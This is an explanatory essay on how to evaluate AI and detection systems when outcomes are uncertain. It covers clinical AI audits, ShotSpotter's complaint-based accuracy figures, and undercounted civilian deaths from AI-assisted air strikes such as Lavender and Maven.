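A helpful model can appear to be failing. If doctors give preventive drugs to people with a high predicted risk of a heart attack, fewer of those people will have one, and the model's discrimination may fall. A hospital that monitors only accuracy might then withdraw the model.

Van Amsterdam and colleagues recommend a trial that randomly gives some doctors access to the model, then compares outcomes for all their patients with outcomes for all the other doctors' patients. Comparing outcomes before and after deployment, as with New Jersey's bail reform, is easier but less reliable.

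### Judging decisions by what doctors could have known

A patient's final diagnosis can also be a poor guide to the quality of the advice given along the way. In *Right Diagnosis, Unsafe Route*, Chen, Jiang and colleagues (2026) report an audit that scored both. They replayed 300 cases, mostly real heart patients' hospital stays, in stages. At each stage, an AI system received only the evidence available by then and had to recommend tests and treatment and advise whether to send the patient home.

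An AI judge scored every decision. People with clinical backgrounds scored a sample, and senior physicians settled the largest disagreements. The researchers used these scores to correct the AI judge's rates. A decision counted as potentially unsafe if following it could have caused moderate or severe harm, whether or not anyone would have been hurt.

| Cases | Acceptable diagnoses reached through a potentially unsafe decision | Average stages per case |
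|---|---|---|
| Chinese hospital | 55.2% | 4.8 |
| American hospital | 76.2% | 5.8 |
| Teaching cases | 39.6% | 2.7 |

The most accurate systems were not always the safest. On the Chinese cases, Gemma-3-27B reached an acceptable diagnosis more often than DeepSeek-V4-Pro but was more likely to make an unsafe decision in the process. GPT-5.6 Sol reached an acceptable diagnosis in 91.6% of cases, but 35.2% of those involved an unsafe decision, so it reached an acceptable diagnosis safely in about 59% of all cases. The most common failure overall was leaving out something urgent.

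These rates depend partly on the length of the case, because a case counts if even one decision before the final stage is unsafe. If each of those decisions had a 20% chance of being unsafe, the three sets of cases would have rates of about 57%, 66% and 32%. Hospitals should therefore compare systems on the same cases.

The raters also knew each patient's final diagnosis, because it can reveal risks that a reviewer would otherwise overlook. The AI judge's instructions included rules against hindsight, such as not penalising a system for missing a diagnosis that the evidence didn't yet support. These rules probably reduce hindsight bias but can't remove it. A second group of raters who didn't know the diagnosis would show how much remains.

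An audit like this can be done without knowing the outcome for certain, but it depends on an agreed idea of harm. Clinicians don't fully share one, even when they have the same information. When ten raters judged the same 50 errors in a pilot, their agreement on potential harm was 0.16, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The AI judge called 50% of decisions potentially unsafe, compared with 23.5% under the human reference standard.

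### Estimating accuracy with no labels

Hospitals often want to know how an AI performs on new patients before anyone has diagnosed them. The simplest way to estimate its accuracy is to average its confidence in its answers. If the AI is calibrated and the average is 90%, about 90% of its answers should be right. But this method assumes the AI is calibrated, which an evaluator would want to check.

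*Label-free estimation of clinically relevant performance metrics under distribution shifts* (Flühmann, Bissoto et al., 2025) tested several refinements of this idea on chest X-rays. The estimates of accuracy were off by less than one percentage point on average for images from the hospitals where the models had been trained, and by about five points for images from elsewhere. When the researchers added white bars to images to mislead the models, the estimated performance fell, but by less than the actual performance.

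All the methods performed poorly when the disease became more or less common. Where 10% of people are ill, 68% of those flagged by the AI with 95% sensitivity and specificity have the disease. Where only 1% are ill, 16% of those flagged have it. The individual scans may look the same in both places, so the AI would report the same confidence, and an estimate based on that confidence would still be 68% where the correct figure is 16%.

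In *SUDO*, Kiyasseh, Cohen and colleagues (2024) proposed a method that relies less on the AI's confidence. Suppose an AI has given a group of new skin images similar probabilities of cancer.

1. The evaluator temporarily labels them all benign and trains a second model to tell them apart from known cancers.
2. The evaluator then labels them all cancerous and trains another model to tell them apart from images known to be benign.
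3. Both new models are tested on a separate set of images with known diagnoses.

If the first model does much better, the group is probably benign. If the two do about equally well, the group is probably a mixture, and a doctor should check the AI's predictions.

On 656 skin images, the gap between the two models correlated strongly with the share of cancers in each group (0.84 for one AI and 0.76 for another, ignoring the sign). The method worked even though both AIs performed much worse on these images than on their original data, which is when it is most needed. The method also ranked the two AIs correctly, but it gives no accuracy figure for either and can't assess a single patient's prediction.

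SUDO's final step still needs images labelled with correct diagnoses. When Kiyasseh and colleagues reversed a random half of those labels in a simulation, SUDO's correlation with the true share fell from 0.99 to 0.33. Reversing half the labels removes all the information in them, so this extreme test reveals little about how SUDO would perform with labels that are wrong 10% of the time. SUDO also became unreliable when each class looked drastically different in the new patients' data than in the old.

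The researchers also tried SUDO on doctors' notes about cancer patients, where an AI estimated how well each patient could manage daily life. Most notes had no recorded answer, but the researchers knew how long the patients had survived. Median survival was 1.87 years for patients whom the AI and SUDO together identified as managing well, and 0.68 years for those identified as managing badly. Unlike the labels, dates of death did not come from the AI or from a doctor's opinion of how the patient was coping. However, survival depends on much besides daily functioning, so it can't confirm individual answers.

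## Gunshot detection and accuracy counted from complaints

A date of death is a useful check on medical AI because the developer can't influence it. But companies that sell AI to the police sometimes keep the record of errors themselves. ShotSpotter, a system that listens for gunfire in about 170 American cities, has a published accuracy of over 97%. Its maker, SoundThinking, calculates that figure from customers' complaints.

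The system uses hidden microphones that pick up loud bangs. *Gunshot Detection* (Mares, 2022) explains that the software works out where a bang came from using the slight differences in when it reaches each microphone. An algorithm filters out sounds that are clearly not gunfire. An employee then listens to the rest, looks at the shape of the sound wave and decides whether to alert the police, ideally within 60 seconds of the shot. The system can't reliably detect shots fired indoors, through a silencer or from very small-calibre guns.

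Officers who go to the location and find a victim or fresh shell casings know the alert was right. Usually they find nothing, either because nobody fired a gun or because the shot left no trace. A shooter can pick up the casings, and a revolver doesn't eject any.

### Errors that customers report

SoundThinking commissioned Edgeworth Analytics' *Independent Audit of the ShotSpotter Accuracy* (2022), which covers 672,496 alerts from 2019 to 2021 and confirms an accuracy of 97.69%. For an error to count, a police department must notice it and report it, and the company must agree after its own review. The company counts false alerts, shots it missed, shots it detected but dismissed as something else, and locations more than 25 metres off. Edgeworth prints no formula, but these rules imply roughly

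published accuracy = 1 − (errors reported by police and accepted by the company ÷ alerts).

Every alert without an accepted complaint therefore counts as correct, including those where officers found nothing but did not report that. The accuracy figure also includes about 12,000 alerts sent to accounts from which the company expected no feedback, although excluding them lowers it by only 0.03 points.

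Suppose a system sends 1,000 alerts, 200 of them false, and makes no other mistakes. Its true accuracy is 80%, but its published accuracy depends on how many of the 200 errors police report and the company accepts.

| Share of errors reported and accepted | Errors counted | Published accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 200 | 80% |
| 50% | 100 | 90% |
| 10% | 20 | 98% |
| 1% | 2 | 99.8% |

A much better system, with only 50 false alerts, would score 97.5% if its customers reported half of them. It would rank below the system in the table if that system's customers reported only a tenth of its false alerts.

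Some kinds of error are also easier to notice than others. The published rates imply about 15,500 errors over the three years, of which only about 2,400 were false alerts (0.36% of all alerts). The rest were missed, dismissed or misplaced shots. Police learn of a missed shot when a victim turns up or someone calls 911, but after a false alert they usually find an empty street and have no evidence that the alert was wrong.

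Police records suggest that much more than 0.36% of alerts are false. According to Brooklyn Defender Services, a public defence organisation, the ACLU of Massachusetts found that 16% of alerts in Boston were triggered by fireworks, backfiring vehicles and other ordinary noises. New York police classed 5% of alerts in June 2023 as unfounded, though fireworks before Independence Day may have raised that month's figure. If these records are right, either police reported few of the false alerts they identified or the company rejected many of the reports.

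### Edgeworth's check on quiet customers

Edgeworth tested whether customers who rarely complain had inflated the accuracy rate. When it removed customers at or below the 10th percentile for reporting possible errors, accuracy fell by less than one percentage point each year. It concluded that the rate was not sensitive to differences in how often customers report errors.

That conclusion is too generous. Removing those few customers lowered the 2019 accuracy from 97.39% to 96.65%, so the error rate rose from 2.61% to 3.35%, an increase of more than a quarter. The increases in 2020 and 2021 were similar. Removing so few customers could have that effect only if they received about a fifth of all alerts or more.

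The check also can't detect errors that every customer under-reports. If every police department reported only one in ten of its false alerts, removing any department would not change the result. Edgeworth also tried assuming that the customers that reported the fewest errors had reported them as often as the customer at the 10th percentile, but that customer seldom reports errors either.

Edgeworth Economics' *Independent Audit of the ShotSpotter Accuracy, 2019-2022* (2023) used the same method and confirmed an accuracy of 97.63% for 2022. Both audits used SoundThinking's data. They support the company's arithmetic, but they can't show how many alerts were real gunfire.

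### What police find at the scene

Public auditors have counted the alerts for which police found evidence of a gun crime. The Chicago Office of Inspector General's report *The Chicago Police Department's Use of ShotSpotter Technology* (2021) covers all 50,176 alerts to which officers responded between January 2020 and May 2021. An alert counted as a success if officers recorded a crime that probably involved a gun, such as a homicide, an armed robbery or the reckless firing of a weapon. This was true of 4,556 alerts, or 9.1%.

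No result was on file for 8,346 alerts, and leaving them out raises the share to 10.9%. The higher figure may be fairer, because many of these alerts may be repeats about the same incidents. City staff had marked almost the same number of alerts, 8,379, as duplicates.

New York uses a broader definition. Police there confirm a shooting if they find a gun, casings, video, a victim or a witness, make an arrest at the scene, or receive a 911 call reporting it. The New York City Comptroller's *Audit Report on the New York City Police Department’s Oversight* (2024) examined eight months from 2022 and 2023, in which police confirmed between 8% and 20% of alerts. In June 2023 they confirmed 122 of 940 alerts, called 47 unfounded and could not settle the other 771. Brooklyn Defender Services later obtained the police log of 75,266 alerts since 2015. Police had confirmed 16.57% of them.

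These figures understate accuracy because they count an alert without evidence as wrong. Police in New York don't update the log if evidence turns up later. In Chicago, officers might find a casing without recording any of the crimes on the inspector general's list. The figures also depend on how thoroughly officers search. *Thinking Through the ShotSpotter Debate* (VerBruggen, 2025) describes departments whose officers only glance around for victims and suspects, and others whose officers search on foot, sometimes with dogs trained to find casings.

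SoundThinking has blamed low confirmation rates on the police response. Brooklyn Defender Services replies that rates are low in many cities with different police forces. But the rates vary widely. Police in Winston-Salem, North Carolina, found distinct evidence of gunfire for 43.3% of alerts, more than three times New York's share in June 2023. Better police searches, quieter streets or fewer fireworks could explain the difference.

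### Between 13% and 95%

The unsettled alerts can be counted both ways to give worst-case bounds on the share that were real gunfire.

| City | Alerts | Evidence of gunfire | Known false alerts | Possible share of real gunfire |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New York, June 2023 | 940 | 13% | 5% | 13–95% |
| Winston-Salem, from August 2021 | about 3,730 | 43% | 1% | 43–99% |
| Chicago, 2020–21 | 50,176 | 9% | Not counted | 9–100% |

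Even the lower limits depend on the confirmed shootings being real. In New York, a 911 call is enough to confirm an alert, but a firework that triggers an alert can also sound like a gunshot to a caller. This is the same problem as with two medical tests that make the same mistakes. There were 911 calls for 89 of the 122 confirmed shootings in June 2023. In the very unlikely case that the calls were the only evidence for all 89 and every caller was wrong, the lower limit would fall from 13% to about 4%.

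Holiday changes in alerts give some indication of where in the range the true figure lies. Brooklyn Defender Services found that alerts in New York rise by 200–250% around 4 July and by 175–375% around New Year's Eve, while the share that police confirm falls. Fireworks probably cause many of the extra alerts, but some people also celebrate by firing guns into the air, which seldom leaves a victim or a witness.

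Comparing alerts with 911 calls avoids some of the uncertainty, because the same police force investigates both. In Kansas City, alerts were 15% more likely than 911 calls to be classed as unfounded, according to the National Institute of Justice's *I Studied ShotSpotter in Chicago and Kansas City*. This suggests that the system is somewhat less reliable than 911 callers, but people may be more likely to call about shootings that leave evidence. VerBruggen reports that only about a quarter of Chicago's alerts in 2024 had a matching 911 call, compared with 152 of the 160 alerts that led officers to give first aid to a gunshot victim.

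SoundThinking argues that police need the alerts because residents fail to report over 80% of gunshots. That figure comes from a 2016 study that used ShotSpotter's own data, so it depends on the alerts being right. Suppose 120 of 1,000 alerts have a matching 911 call. If all 1,000 were gunshots, residents reported 12% of them. If half were fireworks that nobody called about, residents reported 24% of the 500 real gunshots.

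### Tests with known answers

An evaluator can create known outcomes by firing a gun near the microphones and checking whether the system reports it. VerBruggen cites a review by Lawrence and Novak that lists four such tests.

| City | Test shots identified |
|---|---|
| St. Louis | 70% |
| Redwood City, California | 81% |
| Las Vegas | 90% |
| Charleston, South Carolina | Over 99% |

These tests use only gunshots, so they measure how often the system detects a gunshot but not how often it mistakes another sound for one. A system that sent an alert for every loud bang would get a perfect score. The Redwood City results also date from around 2000, so they are weak evidence about today's software.

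A better test would mix gunshots with fireworks and other bangs without telling the company's reviewers. As with medical tests, the share of correct alerts would still depend on how common each sound is. If a system detects 90% of gunshots and mistakes 2% of fireworks for gunfire, 90% of its alerts would be correct on a night with ten shots and 50 fireworks, but only 31% on a 4 July with 20 shots and 2,000 fireworks.

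This matters in court, where the question is whether a particular alert was right. A company representative told the Associated Press that the company's experts had testified in 250 cases in 22 states. In 2021 the MacArthur Justice Center filed its own analysis of Chicago's alerts to support a defendant there who wanted a hearing on their reliability. The analysis found that 85.6% of police responses produced no report of any crime. Neither that figure nor the company's 97% is the probability that a particular alert was a gunshot.

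### Effects on response times and crime

Researchers can measure whether the system helps the police without determining whether any individual alert was real gunfire. *The Impact of Gunshot Detection Technology on Gun Violence* (Piza, Mohler and colleagues, 2024) used over 15 years of data from Chicago and Kansas City to compare covered areas with similar areas that had no microphones. Police responded to gunfire faster in the covered areas, but they didn't solve a larger share of cases, and the number of people shot didn't fall relative to the other areas.

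Other results on speed are mixed. In New York in June 2023, officers arrived an average of 3 minutes 50 seconds after an alert and 5 minutes 28 seconds after a 911 call about shots outdoors. The police say the real advantage is larger, because callers hesitate before dialling. In Detroit, researchers found no meaningful effect on response times, according to the University of Michigan (2026).

SoundThinking's *Response to Campaign Zero Claims* (2024) answers the complaint that ShotSpotter doesn't reduce gun violence with "Wrong expectation". The company has a point, since even a perfectly accurate alert prevents nothing if officers arrive too late. VerBruggen adds that many studies of ShotSpotter's effect on gun violence have wide margins of error and could miss a benefit large enough to justify the cost. These studies can help a city decide whether to buy the system, but they are weak evidence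 about its accuracy.

A study in St. Louis found that 911 calls reporting gunshots fell by about 30% after the microphones were installed, with no significant fall in crime. If residents stop calling because they assume the system has already alerted the police, fewer missed shots are reported, and the published accuracy rate rises even if the system detects no more of them.

### Who gains from the favourable count

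SoundThinking decides which complaints to accept, and its contracts can give it a reason to prefer false alerts to missed shots. New York's contract sets a target of 90% for

alerts ÷ (alerts + missed shootings + shootings dismissed as other sounds).

If the company falls short in a borough in at least two months of a quarter, it owes a credit worth two weeks of that borough's fees. False alerts don't lower this score and can raise it. In February 2022, Manhattan had 105 alerts, 25 missed shootings and five dismissed ones, for a score of 78%. Adding 165 false alerts from fireworks would have raised the score to 90%.

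A fairer measure would be the share of confirmed shootings that the system reported. If police confirmed 8–20% of those 105 alerts, as they did citywide in the months the auditors sampled, the system reported only about 22–41% of the borough's confirmed shootings. This estimate is for the system's worst month of the year in its worst borough, so the share was probably higher in other months and boroughs.

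SoundThinking calls the claim that it isn't contractually liable for false alerts "Absolutely false". Other contracts may well hold it liable, but New York's performance formula excludes false alerts.

The contract also gives police a reason to report missed shootings, since these can earn the city a credit, but little reason to report false alerts. Officials who requested or renewed the system have a further reason not to look for evidence that it fails. The comptroller recommended a thorough evaluation before New York renewed its contract in December 2024. The police replied in June that this was not feasible, although almost six months remained. They had been logging confirmed alerts since 2015 without publishing the results.

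Critics can also choose a count that favours their case. Brooklyn Defender Services describes New York's alerts as "largely false", but its data show only that most were unconfirmed.

City councils still have to decide whether to pay for gunshot detection without a reliable accuracy rate. In June 2026, Detroit renewed its ShotSpotter contract for $2.1 million by five votes to four (WRGA, *Detroit City Council narrowly votes to renew ShotSpotter gunshot detection contract*, 2026). In December 2026, Phoenix agreed to spend up to $6.1 million over five years on FireFLY, a rival system. The police department's own evaluation found that the sensors had cut response times from 18 minutes to 12, according to Buchanan's *Phoenix renews $6M contract for controversial gunshot detection tech* (2026). A police commander said that crime had fallen in the areas with sensors, but acknowledged that too many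 other things had changed to credit FireFLY with the drop.

Chicago stopped using ShotSpotter in 2024 and now plans to replace it. In November 2026, its council gave the procurement chief 30 days to award a contract or explain the delay (Lum, 2026, *Chicago City Council sets 30-day deadline for ShotSpotter replacement*). A city choosing a vendor could require it to accept unannounced tests with both gunshots and fireworks, and to publish unsettled alerts as a separate category. The city could also have officers search thoroughly after 200 randomly chosen alerts. If they found evidence of gunfire at 60% of those scenes, at least 60% of all alerts would probably be real, with a margin of error of seven percentage points. That would be a much more useful lower limit than the 9% from Chicago's ordinary police records.

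## Air strikes whose results the attacker counts

After a gunshot alert, a city can at least send officers to search the street. An air strike usually hits enemy territory, where the attacker can't search and the dead are hard to identify. Those who assess the strike mostly rely on the same drones, informants and analysts as those who chose the target. If analysts mistook a family for fighters before the strike, the assessors will probably still record them as fighters afterwards.

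An evaluator would want to know whether the target was what the attacker believed, and whether civilians died. A strike can hit a real headquarters and also kill the neighbours, or hit the wrong building when nobody is home, so civilian deaths are only a proxy for the accuracy of a target recommendation. However, outsiders can count deaths more easily than they can check what the target was.

### A door-to-door survey in Iraq

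In 2014 an American-led coalition began bombing the armed group Islamic State in Iraq and Syria. According to the coalition's own data, 89 of its more than 14,000 air strikes in Iraq, about one in 157, killed civilians. *The Uncounted* (Khan and Gopal, 2017) tested that figure on the ground.

The two journalists chose three areas that Iraqi forces had recently retaken: the centres of two towns, Shura and Qaiyara, and a crowded neighbourhood of east Mosul called Aden. They visited every site in these areas that aircraft had hit under Islamic State rule, 103 in all. They went street by street, used satellite images to find sites they might have missed, and left out damage from ground fighting and demolition. They interviewed witnesses and searched the rubble for bomb fragments and for signs of fighters, such as weapons. They also mapped the houses where Islamic State members had lived, and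 checked every death they were told about with local administrators, security forces or health officials. Because they started from strikes rather than complaints, they could calculate a rate and find deaths that nobody had reported.

The Iraqi air force had bombed the same areas. Coalition analysts first said they had time to check only a handful of sites, but eventually compared all 103 with their strike log. They classed a site as a probable coalition strike if the log listed a strike within 50 metres.

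| Strikes | Number | Killed civilians | Share | Civilians killed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Within 50 metres of a logged strike | 30 | 6 | 20% | At least 21 |
| Within 600 metres of a logged strike | 65 | 15 | 23% | At least 54 |
| Coalition's figures for all of Iraq | Over 14,000 | 89 | 0.6% | 466 |

The strictest group has only 30 strikes, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 10% to 37%. Even 10% is about 15 times the coalition's figure.

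Khan and Gopal reported a 31-fold difference, but they compared three built-up areas with the whole of Iraq. Strikes on remote positions probably kill fewer civilians, which could explain part of the gap. Comparing the two counts for the same strikes avoids this problem. Khan told Airwars, a group that monitors civilian harm, that the survey had found 75 civilian deaths at the 103 sites and that the coalition had acknowledged none of them (*Counting the Uncounted*, 2017).

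The survey may also have missed deaths. Families of Islamic State members had fled or were in camps, so any children they lost are not in the count. Gopal thought the coalition had better informants in this region than elsewhere in Iraq.

In about half of the strikes that killed civilians, the journalists could find no Islamic State target nearby. These cases make up roughly one in ten of all the strikes, which is the closest figure the survey has to a rate of mistaken targets. The figure leaves out strikes on wrong targets that killed nobody, and it may include some strikes where fighters had been there but left no trace.

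More than a month before publication, Khan and Gopal sent the coalition the victims' names, photographs and witnesses' contact details for the deaths near its logged strikes. Three weeks after publication, the coalition had not commented on any of those deaths. Its former commander, Stephen Townsend, had already argued that critics often relied on scant information from questionable sources. Jeffrey Harrigian, who commanded the American air forces in the region, told the journalists that finding the truth would require both the view from the air and the accounts of people on the ground.

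### How the official count stays low

Khan (2021), in *Hidden Pentagon Records Reveal Patterns of Failure in Deadly Airstrikes*, examined 1,311 of the US military's confidential assessments of reported civilian casualties in Iraq and Syria. The New York Times had obtained them through information requests and lawsuits. Reviewers were supposed to call a report credible if the strike had "more likely than not" caused civilian casualties. They judged 216 reports credible, about one in six. Across all 1,311, investigators visited one site and interviewed witnesses or survivors in two cases. The unit that carried out a strike often investigated it too.

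Attackers count the people they kill as enemies by default. In September 2015 the coalition posted a video of what it called a strike on a car-bomb factory in Mosul. The buildings were the homes of Basim Razzo and his brother, and four members of the family died. Analysts had watched the houses for 95 minutes in total and seen no weapons. They had also seen no women or children outdoors, which they took as a sign of a headquarters, although women in the city rarely went out under Islamic State. The following month a coalition review found the report of civilian deaths credible, but the coalition left the deaths out of its public count for more than a year, which a spokesman blamed on "an administrative oversight".

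The burden of proof falls on whoever reports a death. Reviewers closed about a quarter of the rejected cases because the report lacked details such as an exact location, and more than half because they found no matching strike in the logs or too many possible matches. But the logs were unreliable. They recorded the nearest strike to Qaiyara's water plant as 600 metres away, although the coalition had posted a video of a direct hit on the plant. In another case, an officer looked for a reported strike on a funeral by searching near a cemetery, but the mourners had gathered at a house, where Khan found that 11 people had died.

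When reviewers did look at video, it was often too short to show rescuers bringing out bodies. They rejected a report of civilian casualties in Mosul after watching 82 seconds of footage that showed none. More than three years later, after repeated inquiries from the newspaper, the Pentagon acknowledged that sixteen civilians had died.

Reviewers never see a death that nobody reports. Suppose a fifth of strikes kill civilians, someone reports a fifth of those, and reviewers accept one report in six, as in the files. The official rate would be 0.2 × 0.2 × 1/6, or one strike in 150, close to the coalition's one in 157. The share of deadly strikes reported is invented, but the example shows that two ordinary filters, reporting and review, could produce the gap without anyone lying.

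These filters hide some kinds of mistakes more than others. The next table compares the cases the military accepted with the casualty sites that reporters visited.

| | Military's credible cases | Sites reporters visited |
|---|---|---|
| Attackers mistook civilians for fighters | 4% | 17% |
| Attackers failed to detect civilians | About 20% | 37% |
| Children among the dead or injured | 27% | 62% |

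The reporters did not choose their sites at random, so the comparison is rough. But there is good reason to expect the largest gap in the first row. Someone reviewing the video can recognize a passer-by who walks into the picture just before impact as a civilian, but a strike on a family mistaken for fighters looks successful. Lawrence Lewis, a former Pentagon adviser, and a colleague warned in a 2018 military study that such mistakes were probably undercounted. Choosing the wrong target also matters most in judging an AI system that recommends targets. If developers trained or tested a system on these records, they would count many of its worst mistakes as correct.

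A military spokesman, Bill Urban, replied that investigators might be unable to reach sites in hostile territory and that disagreeing with outside groups didn't make the military's efforts less sincere.

### Lavender's 90%

*Lavender* (Abraham, 2024), an investigation for the magazine +972, describes an AI system of the same name that Israel's army used to mark tens of thousands of people in Gaza as suspected militants. According to Abraham's sources, about two weeks into the war, intelligence staff manually checked several hundred of the people the system had selected and found it 90% accurate in identifying links to Hamas. The army then reportedly approved sweeping use of its lists.

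The sources were six Israeli intelligence officers who, Common Dreams reports, had first-hand experience of using AI to choose targets. The Guardian's report relied on the same six people, so it is not independent confirmation. The army denied using any AI system that identifies militants. In a statement that DesPardes' *Habsora* quotes, it called Lavender "simply a database" for cross-referencing intelligence. The dispute is partly over what to call the system. A database that helps officers decide who belongs to Hamas can also be wrong about people and would need the same kind of check.

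If the account is right, the army drew a random sample and estimated an error rate, which the coalition never did in Iraq. Democracy Now! reports that the list contained up to 37,000 people, so even a 10% error rate would mean up to 3,700 people with no link to Hamas. If the sample contained 300 people, sampling error alone would leave a range of roughly 2,400 to 5,000.

The larger uncertainty is how the reviewers knew who belonged to Hamas. If they relied on the same intercepted messages and informants' reports as the system, they would tend to share its mistakes, just as a medical test can share the errors of its reference standard. The table shows what a measured accuracy of 90% would mean if reviewers noticed only some of the system's errors and never rejected a real member.

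| Share of errors that reviewers notice | True accuracy | People wrongly listed, out of 37,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 90% | 3,700 |
| 50% | 80% | 7,400 |
| 25% | 60% | 14,800 |

Reviewers might also have rejected some real members for lack of evidence, in which case the system was more accurate than they thought. A larger sample would not help tell these possibilities apart. The army would need evidence the system had not used, such as later interrogations or captured membership records.

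The check also covered less than the decision required. Someone can have a link to Hamas without being a fighter, and a correct name doesn't show who else is in the house. The result applies only to that day's list, so it would no longer hold if officers later lowered the threshold for inclusion.

Officers still had to approve each strike, but one told Abraham that he normally spent about 20 seconds on a target, mainly to make sure it was a man (reprinted in Longreads, 2024). This check would catch a woman listed by mistake, but not a man with no link to Hamas.

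### Maven and the school in Minab

The American armed forces use Palantir's Maven Smart System, which combines data from drones, satellites and intelligence reports to identify possible targets. The closest thing to an official test result is a set of Pentagon data, now several years old, that was first published in 2024 and is cited by Air Force Times. In those data, Maven identified about 60% of objects correctly, compared with 84% for human analysts, and its accuracy fell below 30% in bad weather or poor visibility. Newer versions may do much better. But even perfect object recognition can only establish that something is a truck or a building, and a target recommendation also depends on who is using that truck or building.

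In February 2026 the United States and Israel attacked Iran. With Maven's help, they struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours and 13,000 within a month, according to *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026). On the first day, missiles hit an elementary school in the town of Minab. Airwars (2026) counted at least 157 dead, most of them children, and identified victims by name where it could.

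The school stood beside a naval base of Iran's Revolutionary Guards, and the military had listed the site as a target years earlier. Commercial satellite images from 2018 showed brightly coloured walls and a football pitch. According to a summary of American reporting by the Chinese news site Ifeng (2026), an American analyst noticed the change in 2019 but recorded it in a system not connected to the main military database. Some staff at Central Command, which ran the operation, had expected Maven to flag outdated information. Palantir said it was not responsible for the underlying data or for finding faults in it.

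Officials disagree about how much to blame the software. In March, officials told The New York Times (2026) that new technology was unlikely to have caused the error, and Semafor's sources blamed people. *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026) reports that by September, officials involved in an unreleased Pentagon review were telling Bloomberg that overreliance on AI had contributed, along with old imagery and staff cuts. These accounts are compatible, because some people failed to update the database and others assumed that the software would detect that it was out of date. An accuracy test of Maven alone would not detect that kind of failure.

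The Decoder reports a proposal to check targets automatically against public services such as Google Maps. Such a check could have identified the school, because it would have added information that the target database lacked. It would help much less with a private house that an informant says belongs to a commander.

The investigators sent their findings to Central Command in April, according to Egypt Independent. In October the Pentagon planned to withhold the report until after the November elections, as the headline of Common Dreams' *Pentagon Plans to Withhold Report on US Massacre of Iranian Kids* (2026) indicates. The commentary *America's AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule* (2026) criticizes the lack of any rule requiring a pause, an independent audit or a public account after a strike causes grave civilian harm.

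The Minab strike became known because the building was a school and so many children died there. An error rate can't be estimated from one notorious error among 13,000 targets, because a mistaken strike on an ordinary house would attract far less attention. Outsiders also might not learn that AI had played a part. In 2019, American helicopters hit a vehicle near the Syrian village of Barisha, killing two farm workers and maiming a third. The military rejected the survivor's claim. Shabibi (2026), in *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose*, reports that Maven had detected the vehicle after human observers missed it. Maven's role became public only in 2026.

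The number of strikes in which Maven's algorithms helped is still classified. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026), a companion version for Airwars, therefore looks at Somalia, where the military introduced Maven in December 2017. It finds that civilian harm rose afterwards. This is a reason to doubt claims that AI has made strikes safer, but a before-and-after comparison can't separate the software's effect from everything else that changed in the campaign.

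### What an independent sample would need

An auditor would need a complete list of strikes with accurate coordinates, and a record, saved before each strike, of the AI's recommendation and confidence. Someone outside the chain of command would then choose a random sample of strikes. Investigators would establish what each target had been from evidence the attacker had not used, such as neighbours' accounts, school registers and death certificates. Those judging the evidence should not see the original intelligence, and a second team should redo some cases to measure how often the two teams agree.

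The sample does not have to be large. If only one strike in 157 killed civilians, which is the official rate, a random sample of 100 strikes would include four or more that killed civilians less than 1% of the time. Finding four would therefore be strong evidence against the official rate. Estimating a rate of about 20% to within five percentage points would take a sample of about 250 strikes, which is less than 2% of the targets hit in Iran in the first month.

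Investigators would not have to reach every site either. Suppose they draw a sample of 200 strikes, reach 140 of the sites and find that 28 of those 140 strikes killed civilians. Depending on what happened at the other 60, the share of the 200 that killed civilians is between 14% and 44%. Even the low end of this wide range is far above one in 157.

The audit could also include targets that the AI recommended and commanders rejected. Without them, an auditor could measure how often strikes hit the wrong target but not how often the AI recommended the wrong target, because commanders may have caught some of its mistakes. Investigators can still find out who lived in a house that wasn't bombed, so rejecting a target doesn't hide the outcome the way detaining a defendant does.

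The coalition cited access and security as its reasons for not routinely sending investigators to strike sites. These were real obstacles while Islamic State held the ground, but much less convincing reasons once allied Iraqi forces had retaken it. Two journalists then surveyed 103 sites as part of an 18-month investigation, and the coalition could have surveyed sites in any town its allies controlled.

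The objection is stronger in Iran. The United States doesn't control the ground, and the Iranian government, which does, has its own interest in the count. Iranian state media reported a toll of 182 at Minab, while Airwars' minimum is 157. Until neutral investigators can visit, an auditor could draw a random sample of strikes and examine each one remotely, using satellite images, videos and lists of named victims. Deaths in places with few phones or cameras would be easier to miss, so the result would probably be a lower limit. The auditor would still need a full list of strikes, which only the attackers can supply.
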